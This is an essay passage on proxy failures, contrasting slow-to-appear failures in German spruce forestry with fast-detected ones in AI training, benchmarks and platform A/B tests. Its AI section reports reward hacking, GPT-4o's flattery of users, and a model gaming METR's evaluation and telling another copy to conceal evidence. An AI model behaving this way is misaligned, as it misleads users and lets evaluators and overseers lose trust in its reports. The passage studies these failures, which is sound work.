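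The failing stands, planted between years 100 and 130, are not due for felling until years 200 to 230. From year 130 until then, the foresters work through the remaining 70,000 hectares of first-crop spruce, much of which is still growing well. They could fell the young failing stands early, but they would lose most of the timber's value and disturb the supply of wood. Modern planners also worry about disturbing supply. *Temperate forests can deliver future wood demand and climate-change mitigation* models a Sitka spruce forest of the same size, with 2,000 hectares of each age on a 50-year rotation. The model takes 50 years to phase in a rotation just five years shorter, to avoid shocking the ecosystem or the yearly wood supply.

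Detecting the poor second crop sooner would help little. If foresters noticed it after 10 years instead of 30, they would still have converted the whole forest, although only 10,000 hectares would carry a second spruce crop and recovery would end in year 210. A convincing soil test in year 30 would help far more. If foresters argued about the result for five years and then stopped converting the forest, they would have converted only 35,000 hectares. Those stands would be ready to harvest between years 100 and 135, and foresters would not replant them with spruce.

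Limiting the rate of conversion to spruce would also work. If foresters put spruce on only one felled plot in five and replanted the rest with mixed woods, they would have 20,000 hectares of spruce when the second crop began, however late they detected the problem. Real forests never followed such a neat schedule, because villagers went on grazing animals and cutting firewood, and storms and fires changed the plans. But Scott reports that foresters applied the method as rigorously as they could to most large German forests through much of the nineteenth century. By the century's end, the German model had also become standard abroad, before many second crops were old enough to judge.

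### The quicker signals foresters had

Nineteenth-century foresters could estimate growth without waiting for a harvest. The simplest way was to compare stands of different ages. If stands of 20, 40, 60 and 80 years grow on similar ground, a forester can treat them as four stages in the life of one stand and draw a growth curve in a single summer. Yield tables relied heavily on this method. It assumes that the 80-year-old stand had the same soil, seed and treatment as the 20-year-old one, which is often untrue.

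A more reliable method is a permanent plot, which foresters mark out and measure again every few years. Adam Schwappach, one of the founders of German yield research, learned this from his own 1905 yield table for oak, which Pretzsch describes in *Density and growth of forest stands revisited* (2020). The table drew on 133 plots, but Schwappach had measured 99 of them only once. From a single measurement, a forester can tell how much wood is standing, but not how the trees have grown since the last thinning, when some trees were removed to give the others room. The table was too optimistic about how well oak stands make up for the trees removed. After measuring the plots again, Schwappach issued a second version in 1920, with lower growth estimates and many fewer trees per hectare.

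This correction took fifteen years, though Plochmann said German foresters grew oak on rotations of up to 320 years when they wanted veneer. Schwappach didn't have to wait for his oaks to mature, because his error concerned how stands were already growing, and repeated measurement could reveal it. Foresters could not have found the weakness of second-crop spruce this way, however often they measured the first crop.

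The permanent plots have also overturned conclusions about spruce. Pretzsch analysed 22 thinning experiments in Germany, the oldest from 1882, measured every seven years on average. A moderately thinned stand can grow faster than an unthinned one in the years just after thinning, but the unthinned plots produced the most wood over a stand's whole life. On the best sites, repeatedly removing the smaller trees to keep a stand at half its natural density reduced total yield by 26 percent by age 100. A forester who checked only the first few years after thinning would sometimes have recommended the method that produced less wood.

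Even these plots have not settled the question. Two years earlier, Pretzsch and colleagues had written that unthinned stands often fall short of the maximum total yield, citing work on a range of species and countries. They also warned that the ranking of treatments often changes once trees are past their youth, so the best treatment at 20 years may not be the best at 80. A forester can read a tree's past growth from its rings, but the survivors' rings don't record the trees that foresters removed decades earlier. The early experiments were also statistically weak, with only one plot for each treatment at each site.

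A permanent plot that foresters set up in 1880 in a 40-year-old spruce stand would have had its second crop only around 1940, if the rotation was 100 years. A forester could have graded any young second crop by its height in a day, but a single comparison would have left uncertainty about the effects of soil and weather. The research stations were therefore set up in time to follow the growth of first crops closely, but the height check was the only early way to assess the second crop.

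### How much of the delay was avoidable

Foresters could have saved up to fifty years on the oldest plantations by measuring the second crop as it grew, but almost no time where that crop was little more than a decade old in 1923.

Soil measurements could have shortened the wait further, since they don't depend on a second crop. By Scott's account, the chemist Justus von Liebig identified the main nutrients in soil in 1840, when much of the first spruce was still young. Foresters could have measured the depth of the humus under spruce and under the beech next to it without any chemistry. Hesselman (1926) studied the humus of Swedish conifer forests and how it depends on their management in *Studier över barrskogens humustäcke, dess egenskaper och beroende av skogsvården*. But *Actual European forest management by region, tree species and owner* notes that even national inventories of trees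 began only in the early twentieth century. Germany's first national inventory of forest soils ran from 1989 to 1992.

An earlier soil survey would have given foresters only a warning. Thick humus under spruce might have meant a poor second crop or might have meant very little, as the mixed results from Austria and the tall trees at Höglwald suggest. Foresters would have had to decide whether to give up a profitable crop over a measurement whose meaning nobody had confirmed. They could, however, have held back from planting spruce where the warning was strongest, such as on the wet clay.

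Heeding Cotta, who wrote in 1828, would have saved foresters the most time. But he was wrong about growth on many sites, so they could point to a real error when they dismissed the rest of his case. They would have done better to judge each of his claims separately. He said that mixed woods lose less to storms and insects, for example. Foresters could have checked this against damage records long before a second harvest, because storms and insects strike stands of any age.

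The forest services were also slow to correct problems that had nothing to do with biology. In the 1960s the Bavarian public wanted to use the forests for recreation, and Plochmann said that younger foresters had told the service so ten or fifteen years before. The reply was "Oh, you young men, you young revolutionary men." He said the service still had no budget for wastebaskets because it had never asked parliament for one. Anyone walking through the woods outside Munich could see this problem, but the service took more than a decade to begin to act.

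*Effects of lag time in forest restoration and management* (Puettmann and Bauhus, 2023) divides the delay in correcting course into several parts. Managers must decide what to do and then do it. The forest then takes time to respond, and longer still to provide what people want from it. These steps overlap, so early preparation can shorten several of them. The paper's example is the emerald ash borer, a beetle that kills ash trees. American officials confirmed it in Michigan in 2002, and it reached Oregon in 2022. By then, Oregon's forestry and agriculture departments had written a plan for its arrival, because they had been able to watch what it did elsewhere. The foresters who adopted spruce early had no such example, but those who adopted it a few decades later could have watched the early adopters.

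Researchers today have better instruments but still tend to stop after one crop. *Effects of harvest treatments on forest carbon pools in eastern North America* compares felling methods over a single cycle and cautions that the results for soil may differ over several. *Long-Term Ecological Impacts of Norway Spruce Plantations on Biodiversity and Microhabitat Conditions*, a study of plantations in the mountains of northern Italy, finds that the long-term effects of spruce on soil are still poorly monitored. Pretzsch and colleagues report that forest owners and funders have been giving up long-term plots to save money, since few funders want to wait more than a couple of years for a first result. It would take another 150 years to replace those plots' records.

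## Which proxy failures do fast training and testing catch?

Unlike foresters, developers can repeat most machine learning experiments in hours or weeks. This speed protects against the many proxy failures whose harm exists as soon as training ends. The onset delay for these failures is close to zero, so developers only have to test for them.

### Optimizing against a learned judge

Chatbot developers want answers that people judge to be good, but they can't ask a person about every answer the chatbot produces in training. Instead they show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The reward model can then score any number of answers with little effort. Its score is a proxy for the target, human judgment.

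*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when developers optimize such a score too far. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the OpenAI researchers instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They then trained the proxies, smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

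The researchers then raised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To express how hard they had pushed, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when two systems give the same answers with the same probabilities, and it grows as their answers diverge. They measured it between the optimized system and the original and called its square root d. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

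KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and d = √KL

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Choosing from 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, and choosing from 1,000 gives about 2.4.

Averaged over many questions, the gold score R followed a simple curve for each method:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain over the original system, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constant α describes how much the system gains from each unit of d before the gain starts to wear off, and β describes how quickly it wears off. Gao and colleagues estimated both from the data, separately for each method and each size of reward model. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested whether it held for up to 60,000.

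As an example with invented numbers, take best-of-n sampling with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and suppose that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. (In the real experiments it rose roughly in line with d, though not exactly.)

| Answers to choose from | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.75 |

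The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here, where it reaches α²/4β, or 1. A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the peak score, apparently by mistake. At d = 4 the gain would be gone, although getting there would take about 24 million answers to each question. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gently.

In the last row, the proxy score exceeds the gold score by 2.85. By Gao and colleagues' account, 0.6 of this gap is regressional Goodhart, which arises because picking high scorers also picks lucky ones. It equals 0.6 because the proxy gains 0.2 more than α for each unit of d. The remaining 2.25 comes from the β term, which they expect to be mostly extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better, and will keep preferring them long after extra length stops helping.

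One of the questions in the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Anyone who read both answers would have known that the sponge was the better one.

This is the best evidence for the contrast with forestry. The gold score rose and fell within one experiment, so anyone who had it could see where to stop. Developers can go back to the best copy they saved, whereas foresters could not see the fall until they had replanted.

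Fast training also lets developers update the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning raises the gold score by β × d × ln k. With β = 0.25 and d = 3, retraining four times would add about 1. They did not test this prediction, and it assumes that α and β stay the same after each retraining.

The experiment depends on the gold score, which real developers lack. They can approximate it by asking people to judge a sample of the optimized system's answers, provided those people judge well. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out any mismatch between what the judges prefer and what people really want. The riddle shows how large this mismatch can be. With 30,000 answers to choose from, the proxy picked a rambling sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored above "A sponge".

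### What later work changed

The models of 2022 were small by present standards, but the rise and fall has reappeared in later experiments. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that other researchers found it even when they trained a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model.

Developers can try to make the proxy harder to exploit by training an ensemble of several reward models and combining their scores, so that a quirk in one counts for less. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that larger reward models and more data also reduce the problem but are not always practical. Aouad and colleagues cite another study whose title makes the more guarded claim that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

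Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they couldn't fit a clean curve to the effect. Aouad and colleagues fitted one using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each one made possible. This peak score grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

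If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 300,000 comparisons would give a peak only about 40 percent higher than 600 would. The data rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M for the smallest proxy, where the two curves explain 99.2 and 99.0 percent of the variation.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of M, because a tighter limit wastes some of the data and a looser one risks overoptimization. Developers who know how much preference data they have can therefore estimate roughly where the peak will be before they start. But Aouad and colleagues also used a model as the judge and leave tests with human preferences to later work.

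### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of a proxy failure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

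The detection delay was about three days and the correction delay about two. OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because it still had the old model, whereas a forester who regretted felling a beech wood could not quickly restore it.

Many users were still exposed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post on the episode, reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users. VentureBeat (2025) attributes the withdrawal to widespread reports that the model was endorsing almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans.

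Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and general usefulness, showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company relied on the evaluations and the A/B test despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

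The A/B test could hardly have caught the fault. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The A/B test measured users' ratings, their preferences between paired answers, and how much they used the system. A model that had learned to please users would naturally do well on these measures. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's own summary, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". (How well short experiments predict long-run effects is a question that online platforms have faced for years.)

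The only warning before release came from testers, who read the answers, compared them with their own idea of a good answer, and felt uneasy. Measuring the same proxy a second time gave fast feedback but did not help.

### When a model games the test

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, encountered a different kind of failure in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The target is the ability to do software work, and the proxy is the number of test tasks the model passes.

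METR found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model hid code in an intermediate submission to learn what the hidden tests checked. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to score these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
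|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

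Testing revealed the failure quickly, during the evaluation itself, but nobody got a sound measurement to replace the failed one. METR was in the position of a forester who knows that the height check gives wrong grades but doesn't know the right ones.

OpenAI reports that it improved the training data and the grading during reinforcement learning for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, and that this model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of what it is authorized to do. The comparison comes from new tests that OpenAI ran itself.

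### A benchmark that lasted eighteen months

Sometimes the failed proxy is the test itself. SWE-bench is a set of programming problems taken from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model gets a real bug report and the code as it stood before the repair, and has to write a repair that passes tests it can't see. In August 2024 OpenAI published an improved version, SWE-bench Verified, with 500 problems chosen from 1,699 after three expert engineers had checked each one. Developers soon adopted the score as a standard measure of coding ability.

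In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems.

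The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it had named the function something else. Other tests checked for features that the problem description left out.

That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. A model that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84 percent, only three points above the best score at the time. The benchmark could therefore no longer separate models that were better at programming from worse ones near the top of the scale.

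A second fault pushed scores up. The problems and their solutions were public, so AI developers had included some of them in training data. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of the original repairs or problem descriptions from memory. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers considered nearly impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled which version of the software had introduced a feature the hidden tests required.

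OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and withdrew the recommendation about five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Leading models' pass rate on its public tasks had risen from 23.3 percent to 80.3 percent in eight months. If only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, at least ten percentage points of the top score came from passing broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so loose that incomplete repairs could pass.

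The second audit was cheaper and came sooner, partly because OpenAI used its models to inspect the tasks. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents judged 200 of them broken, and the engineers 249. OpenAI says such flaws have recently become much easier to find. If that continues, the delay in detecting bad benchmarks should keep shrinking, although human reviewers were still finding faults that the agents missed.

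### Repairing failures automatically

Once a failure has a test, developers can also correct it sooner. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an automated agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a request phrased to get around a model's refusals. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study from Anthropic's fellowship program, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They set AI agents to reduce each of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, in small open models.

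For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, sent the result to a separate evaluator, and then tried again. The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each failure and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed. A method that raised a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 had closed half the gap.

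Chen and colleagues designed the score to resist gaming. They combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept an extra benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement carried over to new material.

It did for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in most cases they reduced the bad behaviour when another model probed for it in longer conversations. Anthropic reports that the automated methods closed 85 percent of the gap for deception, compared with 20 percent for ideas from human researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the automated figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.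 Even so, the agents overtook the best human idea in only 6.4 hours on average.

The improvement did not carry over when the agents optimized a single benchmark, which is ordinary proxy failure. The check for lost abilities was also limited. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but they could only detect a drop of about 11 to 13 points. The selected methods all passed, even though they lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, and in five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

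Monitoring software also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. Most were attempts to get a luckier score by running the same method again, and some copied a benchmark's format into the training data. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study began with failures that already had benchmarks. Chen and colleagues say their agents would have nothing to work on where a failure is new or rare. They also expect some harder failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, so each test for them would also take days.

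### Why these failures came to light quickly

| Proxy | How the failure showed | Who noticed | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward model's score | Gold score fell while the proxy score rose | Gao and colleagues | Within one experiment |
| User ratings and OpenAI's other reward signals for GPT-4o | Flattering, over-agreeable answers | Users, outside experts and OpenAI | About 3 days after release |
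| Tasks passed by GPT-5.6 Sol | The model exploited the test environment | METR | During the evaluation |
| SWE-bench Verified score | Tests rejected correct repairs, and models solved near-impossible problems | OpenAI | 18 months after publication |
| SWE-bench Pro score | Tests were too strict or too loose | OpenAI | About 5 months after OpenAI recommended it |
| Automated researchers' benchmark scores | Repeated runs and copied test formats | Monitoring software | After runs of up to 48 hours |

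The people who caught these failures could check the target without relying on the proxy. Gao and colleagues had the gold score, METR could read what GPT-5.6 Sol had submitted, and engineers could judge for themselves whether a repair fixed the bug. ChatGPT's users needed no special tools to recognize absurd praise for a bad idea.

The harm was also visible from the first day in single outputs. One flattering answer, exploit or wrongly rejected repair was enough to show that something was wrong. A forester could not have seen the harm in any single tree of a first spruce crop.

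These conditions make a quick catch possible but don't guarantee one. SWE-bench Verified met both from the day OpenAI published it, yet its flaws went unnoticed for 18 months. The expert reviewers had missed them, and while models were weak, failed tests seemed to be the models' fault. People began to doubt the tests only when models were good enough that their remaining failures looked odd. Eighteen months is about a seventieth of a century, so in this case the advantage over forestry was smaller than the "hundreds of times" one would expect from the difference in training time. GPT-4o's three days are about one twelve-thousandth of a century.

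A list of caught failures also doesn't show how many others escape. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of the severe misalignment it later found when it examined its models' cybersecurity incidents. METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was overt and that OpenAI had found and shared other incidents from its own monitoring, which METR thinks makes it more likely that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might only have learned to avoid detection. It already saw some grounds for this concern, since in one incident OpenAI reported, the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR says that a pre-release evaluation cannot settle the matter, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

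## Do short experiments predict long-run effects?

The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was visible in its answers, but other product changes do harm that no single output shows, because people's habits shift slowly over months. A week-long test can predict such effects but not measure them. Online platforms such as Netflix, YouTube and Facebook have faced this problem for well over a decade, and some have published how their predictions turned out.

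*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Twenty-six experts from 15 platforms and four universities spent a day debating a list of propositions, which they revised afterwards. Their conclusions are mostly shared professional judgment, backed by published experiments where there were any.

### How platforms test a change

In an A/B test, a company randomly splits some of its users into two groups. One group gets a changed product, such as a feed that ranks posts differently, and the other keeps the old one. Because the split is random, the groups are otherwise alike on average. If the difference between their results is larger than chance would plausibly produce, statisticians call it significant, and the company can attribute it to the change.

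Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year. Sigerson and colleagues cite more than 25,000 for Booking.com and about 100,000 for Microsoft. A typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organizations found that most ended within two weeks. Travel sites need longer experiments than social networks because people book trips less often than they check a feed. At least seven platforms have tested some individual changes for three months or more.

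Companies care about longer periods than that. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on an earlier workshop, describes four levels of objective, each a proxy for the next. The ranking formula uses the predicted chance that a particular person will click on a particular item. A team decides whether to launch a change by looking at clicks, views and quality scores over one or two weeks. Its own goals usually cover six to twelve months, and the company as a whole aims at daily users and revenue.

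The standard problem in *Evaluating for the Long Term* is to predict how a new ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users after six months, given only seven days of clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

### Predicting six months from seven days

A surrogate is a short-run measurement that stands in for a long-run effect. The simplest surrogate is an early measurement of the same quantity. For example, a company that cares about daily users in six months counts daily users this week. Sigerson and colleagues call this an autosurrogate and report that more elaborate methods often do no better.

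A surrogate index combines several early measurements to predict a long-run outcome. The company uses the records of past users to fit a formula that predicts their six-month outcome from their first week. It then runs a new experiment for a week and applies the formula to every user in both groups. The difference between the groups' average predictions is its estimate of the long-run effect. If the formula adds 0.8 active days a month for each extra visit in the first week, and the new feed raises visits by 0.1 per person, the predicted gain is 0.08 active days a month.

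This works only under three assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out formally. The first is that nothing hidden influences both who gets the change and how they respond, which random assignment ensures. But platforms usually fit the formula to ordinary records, where a hidden factor may drive both the early measurements and the later outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time watch more in their first week and also stay longer. Suppose that each extra hour in the first week goes with a chance of still using the service after six months that is 5 percentage points higher, but free time accounts for 4 of those points. A feed that gets everyone to watch an extra hour will seem to raise retention by 5 points when it actually raises it by 1. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that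 this can happen even when the change affects the future only through the early measurements.

The mediation assumption is that the change affects long-run outcomes only through those measurements. If two users have the same background and behaved identically in the first week, knowing which of them got the new feed should not help predict their outcomes in six months. Adding more early measurements makes the assumption more plausible. But Sigerson and colleagues note that a permanent change to a service breaks it by definition, because the change keeps affecting people after the test ends.

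Finally, the relationship between first-week and sixth-month results has to be the same in the new experiment as in the old data. Participants in the workshop thought that a formula learned from experiments on notifications could badly mislead a team working on ranking. One participant described how teams can also break the relationship themselves. In past experiments, people who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60, but a team can raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without giving anyone a reason to stay. This is an example of causal Goodhart, as is planting spruce on soil that mixed woods had made.

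### When the early result has the wrong sign

A simple equation shows how a short test can point in the wrong direction:

L = b × s + d

Here s is the short-run effect that the test measures, b is the amount of long-run effect that usually follows from each unit of s, and d is the part of the long-run effect that bypasses the short-run measure. Take a change that raises activity by 0.4 percent in the first week, and suppose b is 0.5. The prediction is a long-run gain of 0.2 percent. If the change also makes people trust the service a little less, and this eventually costs 0.5 percent of activity, then

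L = 0.5 × (+0.4) − 0.5 = −0.3 percent.

The company would launch the change and lose users. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In this example it occurs whenever d is below −0.2.

A week-long test with ten times as many users would measure s more precisely but give no information about d. In the spruce forests, the soil change was the part of the effect that bypassed the proxy. Platforms need to know how often d is large enough to matter.

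### The case for trusting short tests

Most participants did not consider sign reversals a common problem. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction had become significant in the other. This test is lenient, since a result that went from clearly good to slightly bad would not count as a reversal. Google researchers found that a short-run effect was usually a reasonable guide to at least the direction of the long-run effect.

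*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is a more detailed check, using 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms that covered 1,098 altered versions of the service. The researchers predicted each version's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of data, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. If Netflix had launched every version with a statistically significant positive effect, decisions based on the 14-day predictions would have matched those based on the 63-day results about 95 percent of the time.

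The 95 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions made no detectable difference. The two-week predictions identified 65 percent of the versions that the two-month data would have justified launching, and 79 percent of the versions they identified were correct. Suppose the two-month data justified launching 100 of every 1,000 versions. The two-week rule would find 65 of them, miss 35, and launch 17 others by mistake. Those 52 disagreements leave 95 percent agreement, which matches the reported figure. But a manager who never launched anything would agree with the two-month data 90 percent of the time. The outcome was also an average over all 63 days, so more than a fifth of it came from days already used for the prediction.

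Still, no version that was significantly harmful at two months would have passed at two weeks. The errors were missed gains, or launches of versions with no clear effect. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a company could make up for the missed gains by running about 53 percent more experiments, and two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many. The calculation therefore favors the shorter tests despite their errors, but it assumes that extra tests cost almost nothing, that the extra ideas are as good as the old ones and that the gains add up.

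A check over a longer period also favours surrogates. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with those from 18 months of actual revenue and found the two indistinguishable after the first month. Choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months, without the index, did no detectably better than the existing practice. Sigerson and colleagues, who include Eckles, add that the comparison of the index with the true outcome had little statistical power, so it could have missed a real difference.

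### Where short tests mislead

Sigerson and colleagues list three kinds of change whose effects are more likely to reverse over time: changes to how a service judges the quality or relevance of content, aggressive charging in games, and changes to prices for things such as accommodation, where booking lead times can distort a short test. Most of the reversals they report involve quality. The table compares some of these reversals with effects that kept their sign but changed in size.

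| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality filters for a random group | After 1 month, activity up by most measures, views of posts up about 0.4% | After 2 years, activity lower |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | After 3 weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After 3 months, watch time recovered and rose above the comparison group |
| Facebook sends only relevant notifications | Time spent down | After 1 year, time spent up |
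| Pinterest adds badges | Daily users up 7% | Daily users up 2.5% |
| Pandora plays one more ad per hour | In the first month or two, listening down about 0.6% | After 21 months, listening down about 2% |

In Facebook's experiment, switching off the filters against clickbait and "ad farms" (pages that exist mainly to show advertisements) had the largest effects. This fits the equation. People click on misleading headlines today, which raises s, but slowly lose interest in a feed full of them, which lowers d. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

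The evidence for the two best-known cases is second-hand. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's one-month result from a leaked internal document and its two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from Cristos Goodrow, an engineer at the company, as quoted in a 2018 book by John Doerr. Neither account includes the size of the later change, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook's loss after two years was larger than its gain after one month.

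An experiment at Pandora, an American internet radio service, provides much better evidence. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which ran from June 2014 to April 2016 on almost 35 million listeners. Pandora assigned each listener to a schedule of three, four or six breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads a break, and kept them on it throughout. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2.1 percent. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off.

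Goli and colleagues also calculated what they would have found if they had stopped earlier. In the first months, a 1 percent increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02 percent. By the end the reduction was about 0.07 percent, so a test of a month or two could have understated the effect by a factor of three. Only about 18 percent of the lost listening came from shorter listening on active days, while 42 percent came from listening on fewer days and 40 percent from people who stopped using Pandora. A mildly annoyed listener needs many sessions to notice the extra ads and find another service, and habits wear off slowly.

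How long an effect takes to settle depends on the outcome measured as well as the change tested. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2025) reports a second Pandora experiment, on more than seven million people over 18 months. The effect on listening again took more than a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

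A threefold error does not always change a decision. One more ad per hour was an increase of about 28 percent over the usual number. Pandora would expect to play about 27 percent more ads in total based on the early figure, and about 25 percent more based on the final one. A manager who cared only about the number of ads would make the same decision either way, but one who cared about the listeners would not.

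Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads altogether. Running a test for months did not answer this, because the immediate effect of the ads also drifts with the seasons and with other updates, and the drift can be larger than the learning. So after the test they showed the test and control groups identical pages. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked had to come from what the two groups had learned. To track learning during the test, they compared people who had seen the new ads for weeks with a fresh random sample who saw them for only one day.

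The studies usually ran for about three months, so Hohnhold and colleagues had what they called "extremely small data at Google". They used what they learned to cut the number of ads on Google's mobile pages by about 50 percent over two years, and report that this was good for both users and the business. A short test might well have favoured more ads.

Retention, the share of people who keep using a service, is especially slow to respond. According to Sigerson and colleagues, when a social media platform changes how it ranks content, daily use can take about a month to show half of the eventual effect. If the effect approaches its final size along a smooth exponential curve, as Google's ad effects did, a seven-day test measures about 15 percent of it and a 14-day test about 28 percent. The number of users a test needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so detecting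 15 percent of an effect takes about 45 times as many people as detecting all of it. A company that ran a one-week test of the usual size would probably conclude that the change made no difference to retention.

### Why nobody knows how rare reversals are

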